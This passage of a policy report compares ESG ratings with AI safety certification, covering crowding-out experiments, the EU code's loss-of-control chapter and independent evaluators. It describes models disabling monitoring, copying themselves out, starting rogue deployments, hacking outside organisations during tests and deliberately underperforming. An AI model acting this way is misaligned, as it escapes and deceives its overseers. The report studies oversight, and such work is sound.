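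Stating the weights addresses only the smallest source of disagreement identified in *Aggregate Confusion*, the 6%. Other parts of the law may help more. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) describes detailed rules, published in July, on what agencies must disclose about their ratings and how they must separate rating from their other business. If the disclosures show that one agency counts lawsuits and another counts resignations, investors can at least see why the scores differ. The law does not require agencies to use the same method, and it is too recent to tell whether the ratings have improved.

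An equivalent rule for AI certificates could go further with little extra effort. It could require every certificate that mentions catastrophic risk to report the result for that risk separately and to state in one line whether the assessor tested the model, reviewed someone else's tests or only read a policy.

### What carries over to AI

The halo effect probably carries over to AI assessments. An assessor impressed by a developer's privacy programme may judge its tests for dangerous abilities less strictly, particularly if the same person writes both parts of the report. The certifier could assign each risk to a different team and keep the teams from seeing each other's results until they finish.

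ESG ratings had the advantage that investors pay for them, and investors may own shares in hundreds of companies and don't need any particular one to score well. For most AI certificates, the company under assessment pays, so certifiers are likely to face pressure to please it as well as the problems of ESG ratings. Investors or insurers could pay for ratings of AI developers instead, but the ESG experience suggests that this would remove only the pressure to please the developer.

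Outsiders could also check some ESG outcomes. For example, inspectors can measure a power station's emissions and compare them with what its owner reported. Berg (2025) argues that ESG ratings will keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome. Catastrophic risk from AI is even harder to rate, because it has no measurement comparable to a power station's emissions. A test can measure how often a model helps with a dangerous task, but not how likely a disaster is. If a combined AI rating predicted data leaks and wrong answers well, customers might trust its catastrophic-risk score for that reason alone.

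The small number of frontier developers also helps here. ESG agencies rate thousands of companies, so they rely heavily on questionnaires and published documents, whereas an assessor of frontier developers could spend months on each one.

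## Does attention to one problem reduce support for another? Three experiments

Three experiments, two on climate policy and one on AI, have tested whether attention to one problem or solution reduces support for another, and their results differ. Each compared the views of a randomly chosen group that was shown something extra with everyone else's. German investors who rank a green fund above voting for a climate-friendly party, for example, might reasonably lose interest in climate laws. Critics make similar claims about AI. Some say that talk of human extinction distracts people from biased hiring software, and others worry that bias audits and privacy certificates distract from catastrophic risk.

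### A mild policy beside a strong one

In 2019, three researchers at American universities published six experiments on support for a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject the tax. Others also had the option of a "nudge", a much milder policy that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out, and could choose either policy, both or neither.

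Offering the nudge reduced support for the tax, even though participants could choose both. The figures for the tax include people who chose both.

| Participants | Support for the tax without the nudge | Support with the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 201 online participants | 70% | 55% |
| About 400, with a mild description of the tax | 72% | 63% |
| About 400, with the tax's costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
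| About 400, in a later experiment | 45% | 26% |
| About 400, with a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |

The falls in the second and third rows could be due to chance, but the others are probably too large for that. In the last row, a pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax because it did nothing about carbon. This result rules out the simple explanation that people dislike adopting two policies at once.

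The order of the questions also affected support for the tax, which was 61% among participants who decided on the tax first and 43% among those who decided on the nudge first. Support for expanding Social Security fell just as much after people had considered a pension nudge. The easy policy weakened support for the hard one, but considering the tax first did not make the nudge less popular. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, just over half of whom had worked on public policy, support for the carbon tax fell from 76% to 59%.

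In the final experiment, the researchers found two ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when it came first and 60% when the nudge came first. It returned to 72% among people who read that the nudge would do little about total emissions, and to 73% among people who read that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. The warning about the nudge barely reduced support for the nudge, which was 79% with the warning and 82% without it.

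The researchers argue that a nudge offers false hope of solving the problem cheaply, which gives people who want to avoid a painful tax a reason to exaggerate what the nudge can do. But the choices were hypothetical, and many participants were online workers earning 50 cents for a five-minute survey. They may not have had firm views on carbon taxes.

### Testing the "dangerous placebo"

Tariq Fancy, BlackRock's former chief investment officer for sustainable investing, called the practice "a dangerous placebo that harms the public interest" in *The secret diary of a sustainable investor* (2021). Fortune (2021) quoted Fancy warning that it would "slow government action" and comparing it to giving a cancer patient wheatgrass and delaying the chemotherapy.

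The charge is that green funds are a placebo because they do little for the climate, and a dangerous one because people who buy them stop demanding laws. The German survey supports the first claim, since investors expected far more from a green fund than experts did.

*Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2023) tested the second part during a real political campaign. The researchers surveyed a representative sample of 2,051 people in May 2023, the month before the Swiss voted on a law to bring the country's net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050.

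Each participant chose between two real funds in which to invest 1,000 Swiss francs (about $1,100). The control group saw only ordinary financial information, while the treatment group also learned that one of the funds was a climate fund. Everyone then read the arguments for and against the law and could donate up to 250 francs to the campaign they preferred. The researchers carried out the decisions of ten randomly selected participants, so the choices could cost people money.

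The label had a large effect on investment. In the treatment group 77% chose the climate fund, compared with 30% of the control group, who didn't know it was a climate fund. Political support did not fall. After subtracting donations to the law's opponents, the average donation in favour was 35.1 francs in the treatment group and 31.2 francs in the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The treatment group was also slightly more likely to intend to vote for the law, but that could also be chance. Among people in the political centre, whose votes might decide a close referendum, the average net donation was 20 francs in the treatment group and 21 francs in the control group.

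A green fund could reduce political support because investors might think it had already dealt with the problem, or might feel that they had done their share (moral licensing). If either were common, the people who had the most faith in the fund, or felt best about choosing it, should have given less to the campaign, but they gave more. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because committed environmentalists may both trust green funds and donate to climate campaigns.

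The final version, *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), adds a British experiment with similar results. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Does green investing reduce political support for green policy?* (2026), the combined British and Swiss data even show a small increase in support for climate policy.

One choice in a survey can't show how owning a green fund for ten years affects someone. The Swiss campaign was also prominent, with billboards across the country, so voters may have been unusually hard to distract. Raiffeisen, a Swiss bank whose clients hold many sustainable investments, helped pay for the research, but the researchers had registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to look for a convenient result. They acknowledge that politicians, whom they did not test, might see green finance as a reason to leave the problem to investors.

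### Headlines about extinction

The third team, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested the complaint that existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments they ran with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

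The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third.

| Rating of present harms, after extinction headlines | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (5-point scale) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (10-point scale) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
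| Their impact if they happened (10-point scale) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, only the first rise of 0.18 was clearly significant, though the fall of 0.42 came close. That fall is the only sign of distraction in these ratings, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants. Participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

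The usual worry about bundles, however, is the opposite, that attention to privacy and bias will reduce concern about catastrophe. The experiments could help test this, because one group read only about present harms and then rated existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi give no estimate for that comparison in their text, but they have published their data, so another researcher could calculate it.

The method also makes distraction hard to detect. People can rate both problems highly, because raising one rating doesn't require lowering the other. Reading five headlines in a survey is also weak exposure compared with years of news coverage.

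### A substitute or an extra worry

The nudge gave people an easier way to deal with the problem the tax was meant to solve, just as they were deciding whether to support the tax. Extinction headlines offered no such alternative. Learning that AI might escape human control doesn't give anyone an easier way to fix biased hiring software, so it gives them no reason to care less about the bias.

The Swiss result is harder to explain, because participants also got a green option just before a political decision. But the fund was a private investment, whereas the nudge and the tax were government policies. A voter can easily think that savings and laws serve different purposes. The Swiss participants were also deciding about a real law, after weeks of public argument, and could lose money by donating. The studies differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference mattered most.

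Experiments on voluntary environmental programmes are a closer match for a company's voluntary certificate, which falls somewhere between a nudge and a fund. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) found that fairly modest programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

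Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found much less crowding out in two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. Reading about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for a bottle deposit law. Reading about Walmart's efforts on insecticides that harm bees raised support for regulating those insecticides by about 3 points out of 100. People who read about Walmart were more likely to think that companies were already solving the problem, which reduced support for regulation, but they also expected less opposition from Walmart, which increased support. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier test of a whole industry joining, they found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had absorbed the information, support fell by less than 2 points.

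A certificate for one company's refund agent is therefore unlikely to change anyone's mind about AI laws, but one held by every frontier developer might. There are few enough of these developers for all of them to join, which is the situation where Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effect. Kim and colleagues tested only the general public, so their results offer little reassurance about officials, who might see industry-wide certification as a reason to postpone compulsory testing.

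The carbon-tax experiments also suggest that certifiers could easily make lawmakers less likely to mistake a certificate for a substitute, by stating prominently that nobody tested the model for dangerous abilities. The nudge remained popular after a similar warning, but a company paying for a certificate may be less willing to accept a warning on it.

### Effort inside AI companies

None of these studies measured budgets, staff time or the attention of company boards, where the two kinds of work are most likely to compete. Published research gives a rough idea of where effort has gone. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 383 came from five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and 795 from six American universities. The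 companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. Their work on bias declined until, according to Strauss and colleagues, only academics were still paying attention to it.

Papers at research conferences show a similar shift. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The safety category centred on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. It grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

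People who fear that bias work crowds out safety research would expect the opposite trends. But these trends don't show that safety research crowded out ethics research either. The number of papers at these conferences nearly tripled, from 6,946 in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025. A field whose share fell from 4% to 2% would still have grown from about 278 papers to 403. Silva also assigned each paper to a single category, so a paper on both subjects counts towards only one.

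Paper counts are also a poor guide to spending. Strauss and colleagues' alignment category includes methods for training a model to respond as people want, and much of that work improves products but has little to do with catastrophe. They also note that companies keep more of their findings private, and a company may employ hundreds of people on privacy and fairness compliance who never publish anything.

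Frontier developers' safety frameworks are company policies that tie safeguards to a model's abilities. Silva reports that these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but that most have no trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. At most of these developers, then, catastrophic risk already has a formal process that doesn't depend on being bundled with compliance services. That may protect it from competition with everyday compliance, but the frameworks don't show how many people work on catastrophic risk.

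A better study would use developers' time sheets and computing records. Researchers could compare different weeks at the same company, because there are too few frontier developers to reliably compare those with a certificate to those without. This would be possible because managers know months ahead when an auditor will arrive. Suppose a safety team normally spends 400 hours a week testing for dangerous abilities. This falls to 300 hours a week in the six weeks before an audit, then rises to 450 in the six weeks afterwards as the team catches up. The team loses 600 hours and recovers 300, a net loss of about 1.4% of the year's testing. That would matter little unless the loss came just before a release.

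Time sheets would miss decisions that boards make once a year, such as how many safety researchers to hire. To study those, researchers could adapt the carbon-tax experiment. They could tell a random half of several hundred company directors that their company had just earned a certificate covering "AI risk", then ask all the directors to divide a fixed safety budget between everyday compliance and tests for dangerous abilities. If the half told about the certificate gave less to the tests, the researchers could repeat the experiment with one added sentence saying that the certificate did not include any such tests, and see whether directors then gave more to them.

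## The EU code of practice: catastrophic risk in a chapter of its own

In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. It is for companies that develop general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT. The code covers catastrophic risk in a separate chapter instead of bundling it with other topics, and only a few of these companies need to follow that chapter.

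### Three chapters and one threshold

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for every developer of a general-purpose model. They cover documenting the model on a standard form and having a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A small company's model can infringe copyright as easily as a large company's, but it is much less likely to help someone build a biological weapon.

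The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and fall under the stricter rules, though it might be hardly more dangerous.

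The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to use its powers to keep the rules focused on the most capable models, for example by updating the threshold.

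Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that these developers must always assess:

- **Weapons:** the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or cause an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier.
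- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The code's entry on loss of control mentions misalignment, deception and power-seeking. By contrast, AIUC-1 has no test for alignment, and NIST left it off its list of generative AI risks.

The separation is partial, because developers must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including to privacy and non-discrimination. But a developer can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, whereas it must assess all four named risks.

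### Loss of control, from framework to report

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that can work alone for days. The developer first writes a framework that sets out how it assesses risks, who is responsible and what would stop a release. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before release and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

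For loss of control, the framework has to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. In an invented example, a model enters tier 2 if it disables its monitoring software in 1% of attempts, and tier 3 if it can copy itself to an outside computer. The developer describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach the next one. The developer writes the tiers itself, so it could set them too high. But it has to leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model's abilities, so a result of 0.9% might already be too close to tier 2.

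Next, the developer tests the model. The testers must try to bring out its full abilities and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, they get the version with the fewest safeguards and can read its written reasoning. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

Independent outsiders must test the model too. The code defines them as people or organisations with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The developer still chooses them, but has to explain its choice to the AI Office. It can skip outside testing in two situations:

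- **The model is no riskier than an earlier one.** The earlier model must have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. In the latter case, it may never have had an assessment of this kind. The new model's benchmark scores can't be materially higher, so this exception is of little use for a model that advances the frontier.
- **The developer can't find a qualified evaluator.** It must have searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A developer could abuse this exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

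The developer may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and reassess the model, and withhold it or restrict access if necessary.

By the release date, the developer should send the AI Office a report with its reasons for proceeding, the relevant test results and any available reports from outside evaluators. It can take up to 15 more business days if it has sent an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The full report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A regulator can use these to spot a test that was too easy, which would have been difficult with the near-identical reports in the Delve leak. But the developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

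The code also addresses competition for staff within a company. A company can comply by assigning an executive who does not run research or products to monitor these risks. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's suggestion of giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers. The board must also check whether the people responsible have enough staff, money and computing power, though the code sets no minimum.

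### Who signed which chapter

The Commission lists 21 signatories of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It lists xAI separately because xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had not signed any of it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the list.

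Splitting the code into chapters probably gained the safety chapter a signatory, xAI. If the code had been a single document, xAI would have had to accept the copyright rules or refuse the safety commitments along with them. *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (The Decoder, 2025) quotes xAI's complaint that the "copyright provisions are clearly over-reach".

Signing only the safety chapter doesn't show that xAI accepted the more demanding part of the code. Copyright rules can limit the data a developer trains on, while the safety chapter lets it write its own risk tiers. Having a separate safety chapter also didn't persuade Meta, which could have signed that chapter alone, as xAI did.

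A company can also sign only the transparency and copyright chapters. This is reasonable for a small developer, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats signing the safety chapter as optional for companies that don't plan to build a model with systemic risk. If a frontier developer did this, anyone could see that it had declined the chapter on catastrophic risk. By contrast, a company that does the minimum on two of AIUC-1's 51 requirements gets the same certificate as any other certified company.

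The EU can let companies choose which chapters to sign because the law applies to them either way. Those that don't sign a chapter must show that they comply in some other way, so xAI still has copyright duties, and Meta has safety duties for any model with systemic risk. No such law backs a private certificate. If AIUC moved its two requirements on catastrophic harm into a separate, optional certificate, most software companies could skip it without penalty, as buyer D did in the bundling example.

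The chapter is also useful for judging companies that never signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) presents the chapter's rules on outside evaluators as a reference for comparing eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### The fairness rules slipped, but the model rules did not

Most of the AI Act's fairness duties are in its rules for high-risk uses. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* lists recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement among these uses, so the rules cover much of what responsible AI services check. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 and the EU adopted it in June 2026.

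| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts the change, after Parliament's endorsement on 16 June |
| 27 July 2026 | The change takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
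| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Recruitment and credit-scoring systems got a 16-month delay six days before the rules would have applied to them. Cooley, a law firm, gives the date the change took effect, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the two new deadlines.

The Commission's original proposal tied the delay to whether technical standards and arrangements for checking compliance were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The proposal did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, and the rules for those models had a finished code to rely on. If the EU had written one set of duties for both subjects that depended on the same standards, the work on catastrophic risk might have had to wait too.

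This is a good practical argument for keeping catastrophic risk legally separate, but lawmakers can also postpone part of a combined law. A separate chapter is also easier to repeal, because people who care about hiring or credit have no stake in defending it. But the American backlash against ESG showed that when issues share a label, an attack on one can spread to the others.

The delay doesn't prove that concern about catastrophe pushed out concern about fairness. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same amendments widened the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias. This could help with the problem auditors had in New York, where they often didn't know applicants' race or sex. From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

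### The first test of enforcement

The AI Office can now demand information, request access to a model for testing, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its developer up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission. The Office prefers to start with technical discussions, and uses these powers if discussions are not enough.

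In October 2026 the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Both companies had signed the safety chapter, which covers all three subjects, but the office can't tell from a signature what they did, so it is asking them.

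The Commission had not announced a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and they happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches this far. The code's safety chapter covers a model's whole life, including development before release, and its measures include sandboxes, isolated environments that reduce the risk of a model copying itself to outside systems. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend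 the law. If the exemption covers these tests, the AI Office may be unable to fine a company for losing control of a model before release, when nobody yet knows everything the model can do.

### What separation costs

The chapter is deliberately narrow, which lets a small regulator concentrate. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. That is about 2.5 safety staff for each of the 15 developers it has to supervise. If 200 models passed the threshold, there would be about one safety employee for every five models. The experts who led the drafting wanted 100 people in the safety unit. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the whole office, subject to the 2027 budget.

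There are also few outside organisations that can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers. The code could increase demand for their work and help them grow. Until they do, more developers can use the exception for those that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one.

The largest gap is that the chapter leaves out deployers, since it applies to models and not to the products that other companies build with them. The bank with the mortgage chatbot has no duties under it and no particular reason to ask its supplier about loss of control. The bank may also learn little from the developer's report, because the full version goes to the AI Office and the developer publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. AIUC-1 at least requires a software company to obtain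 the developer's test results on weapons and cyberattacks.

Deployers get some protection indirectly. A developer has to consider how other companies are likely to use its model and reassess the risks if that use changes substantially. It must also tell those companies about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. This would help the employee at the chemistry company who didn't know whom to call at the developer.

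### Selling the chapter to everyone else

A vendor has little reason to build a product for 15 customers. If the software costs €1 million to develop, ten frontier developers would each have to pay €100,000 to cover it, but 10,000 ordinary companies only €100 each. The vendor therefore has a motive to put the safety chapter back into a general AI Act package, even though most of its customers don't need to follow that chapter.

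HackerOne, a security company, already presents its usual services as relevant to the code. In *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, Booth and Woolslayer recommend red teaming, procedures for reporting vulnerabilities, and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws). They add that the final code reflects many of the company's recommendations. The chapter mentions red teaming and bug bounties, so a frontier developer could use these services to meet some of its duties. But a bounty for flaws in a public website would not reveal whether a model resists being shut down.

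Compliance vendors can repackage the paperwork even more easily, because METR (2025) published a template for a framework under the code and put it in the public domain. The template has sections on risk tiers, standards for testing and independent assessors. It saves a frontier developer some drafting, but a bank could fill in the same sections without being able to run the tests they describe. Unless the bank is itself developing a model with systemic risk, it would do better to ask its supplier for the test results.

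## Specialist evaluators: catastrophic-risk testing sold on its own

Under the EU code, frontier developers should bring in independent testers, but few organisations can do the work. METR studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents. Apollo Research tests whether models covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. Irregular and Gray Swan are security companies that test models for frontier developers. Some governments also run testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Most of these organisations began by selling or giving away catastrophic-risk testing without privacy or bias checks, so their work can be compared with the bundled services.

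### METR takes no money from developers but needs their help

METR is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It earns a small part of its income under a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss of control. But developers give it large amounts of free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

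This policy makes hiring harder. In an Effective Altruism Forum post on METR's behalf, elizabethbarnes wrote that METR has to compete with developers for staff, because the people who can judge the developers' safety arguments might otherwise work for them.

METR also depends on developers for access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, and METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and test. Without the developer's cooperation, an evaluator has only the access to a closed model that a paying customer has.

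In the most ambitious of these partnerships, in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the written reasoning the models produce before they answer, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop.

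The companies had no right to veto the public report, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that they could remove non-public information about themselves and that any of them could have withdrawn silently partway through. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It was slow to object to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. An evaluator that refuses developers' money can therefore still be under pressure to stay on good terms with them.

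Personal connections are another source. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked several evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI risk.

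### Apollo, Gray Swan and Irregular sell to companies

Apollo Research, by contrast, left its nonprofit sponsor in January 2026 and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It said that demand for its work was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to build products. To protect its mission, it reserved one of its three board seats for an independent director who may put the mission ahead of other considerations, with a second such seat if the board grows to six.

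Apollo Research's main product is Watcher, which lets companies monitor and control the AI agents that write their code. According to an Apollo job advertisement, Watcher addresses deception and attempts to escape oversight as well as security concerns. It therefore bundles alignment with security, and includes more alignment than AIUC-1 does. A company that buys Watcher to stop an agent leaking passwords also gets software that checks whether the agent is working against its users.

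Gray Swan sells to both frontier developers and ordinary companies. It raised $40 million in May 2026 and had more than 20 customers, according to its own announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026). More than 15,000 people compete to make AI models misbehave on its Arena platform, and Gray Swan uses over a million records of their attacks to train both an automated tester and a filter that blocks dangerous behaviour. An attack discovered on a frontier model can therefore improve the filter sold to an ordinary company such as a bank.

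Investors have put even more into other security testers. Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million, was earning millions a year and worked with developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. Dina (2026) reported in *Schwartz: 'There are infinite ways to break an AI'* that Alice, which attacks models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere to find flaws, had raised $140 million. Security may attract investors partly because ordinary companies will pay for it. It is less clear who besides the developers would pay to test whether a model secretly resists retraining.

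Irregular also shows what can go wrong when developers are the customers. It ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into real companies' systems. On 7 August 2026 it declined to say whether clients other than the three then known were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later said that one problem had caused the incidents at all four developers, and that it had told the developers in late July. The public learned about the incidents in stages, and about Google's last (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Four competing developers had the same failure because they shared a tester, and the tester left it to them to tell the public.

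### A few hundred people, with days or weeks for each test

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside evaluation of frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It began building its evaluation team in November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

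The evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks for a test, and often had only days. Most reached the model through the same kind of connection that customers use. Brundage and colleagues list the practical problems this caused, such as very low request limits and developers changing the model partway through a test. If a test needs 20,000 runs and the developer allows 1,000 a day, it takes 20 days and can't be finished in a two-week window.

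Testing just before release can also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

Developers have started to move in this direction. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access, and that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, but Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

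Better access will not help evaluators much unless they have enough people to use it. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need to talk to staff, and that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. By that standard, an organisation of 20 people could not audit a large developer without help.

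### One claim at four levels of assurance

An outside test can mean three weeks of sending prompts to a model or several years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that set out how such tests differ.

Suppose a developer claims that its model doesn't sabotage its tests, meaning it doesn't deliberately do badly to seem less dangerous. The time and access in this table come from the proposal, and the last two columns show how they apply to that claim.

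| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could establish | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model and its written reasoning | The auditor's own tests found no sign of sabotage | The model hides it well, or the developer's account of the training is inaccurate |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, staff interviews | The internal evidence shows no deliberate failure, and the tested model matches the one customers use | The developer left out another version of the model |
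| AAL-3, high | Years; the full model, its training data and relevant internal messages | No known training run appears to have taught the model to fail on purpose | The developer is running a sophisticated deception, or current methods can't detect the sabotage |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The developer almost certainly did not swap the model or hide a training run | Current methods can't detect the sabotage |

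Only AAL-1 was in use when the proposal appeared. The proposal lists METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the earliest examples. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. The top level was not yet feasible, but they thought it might become feasible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

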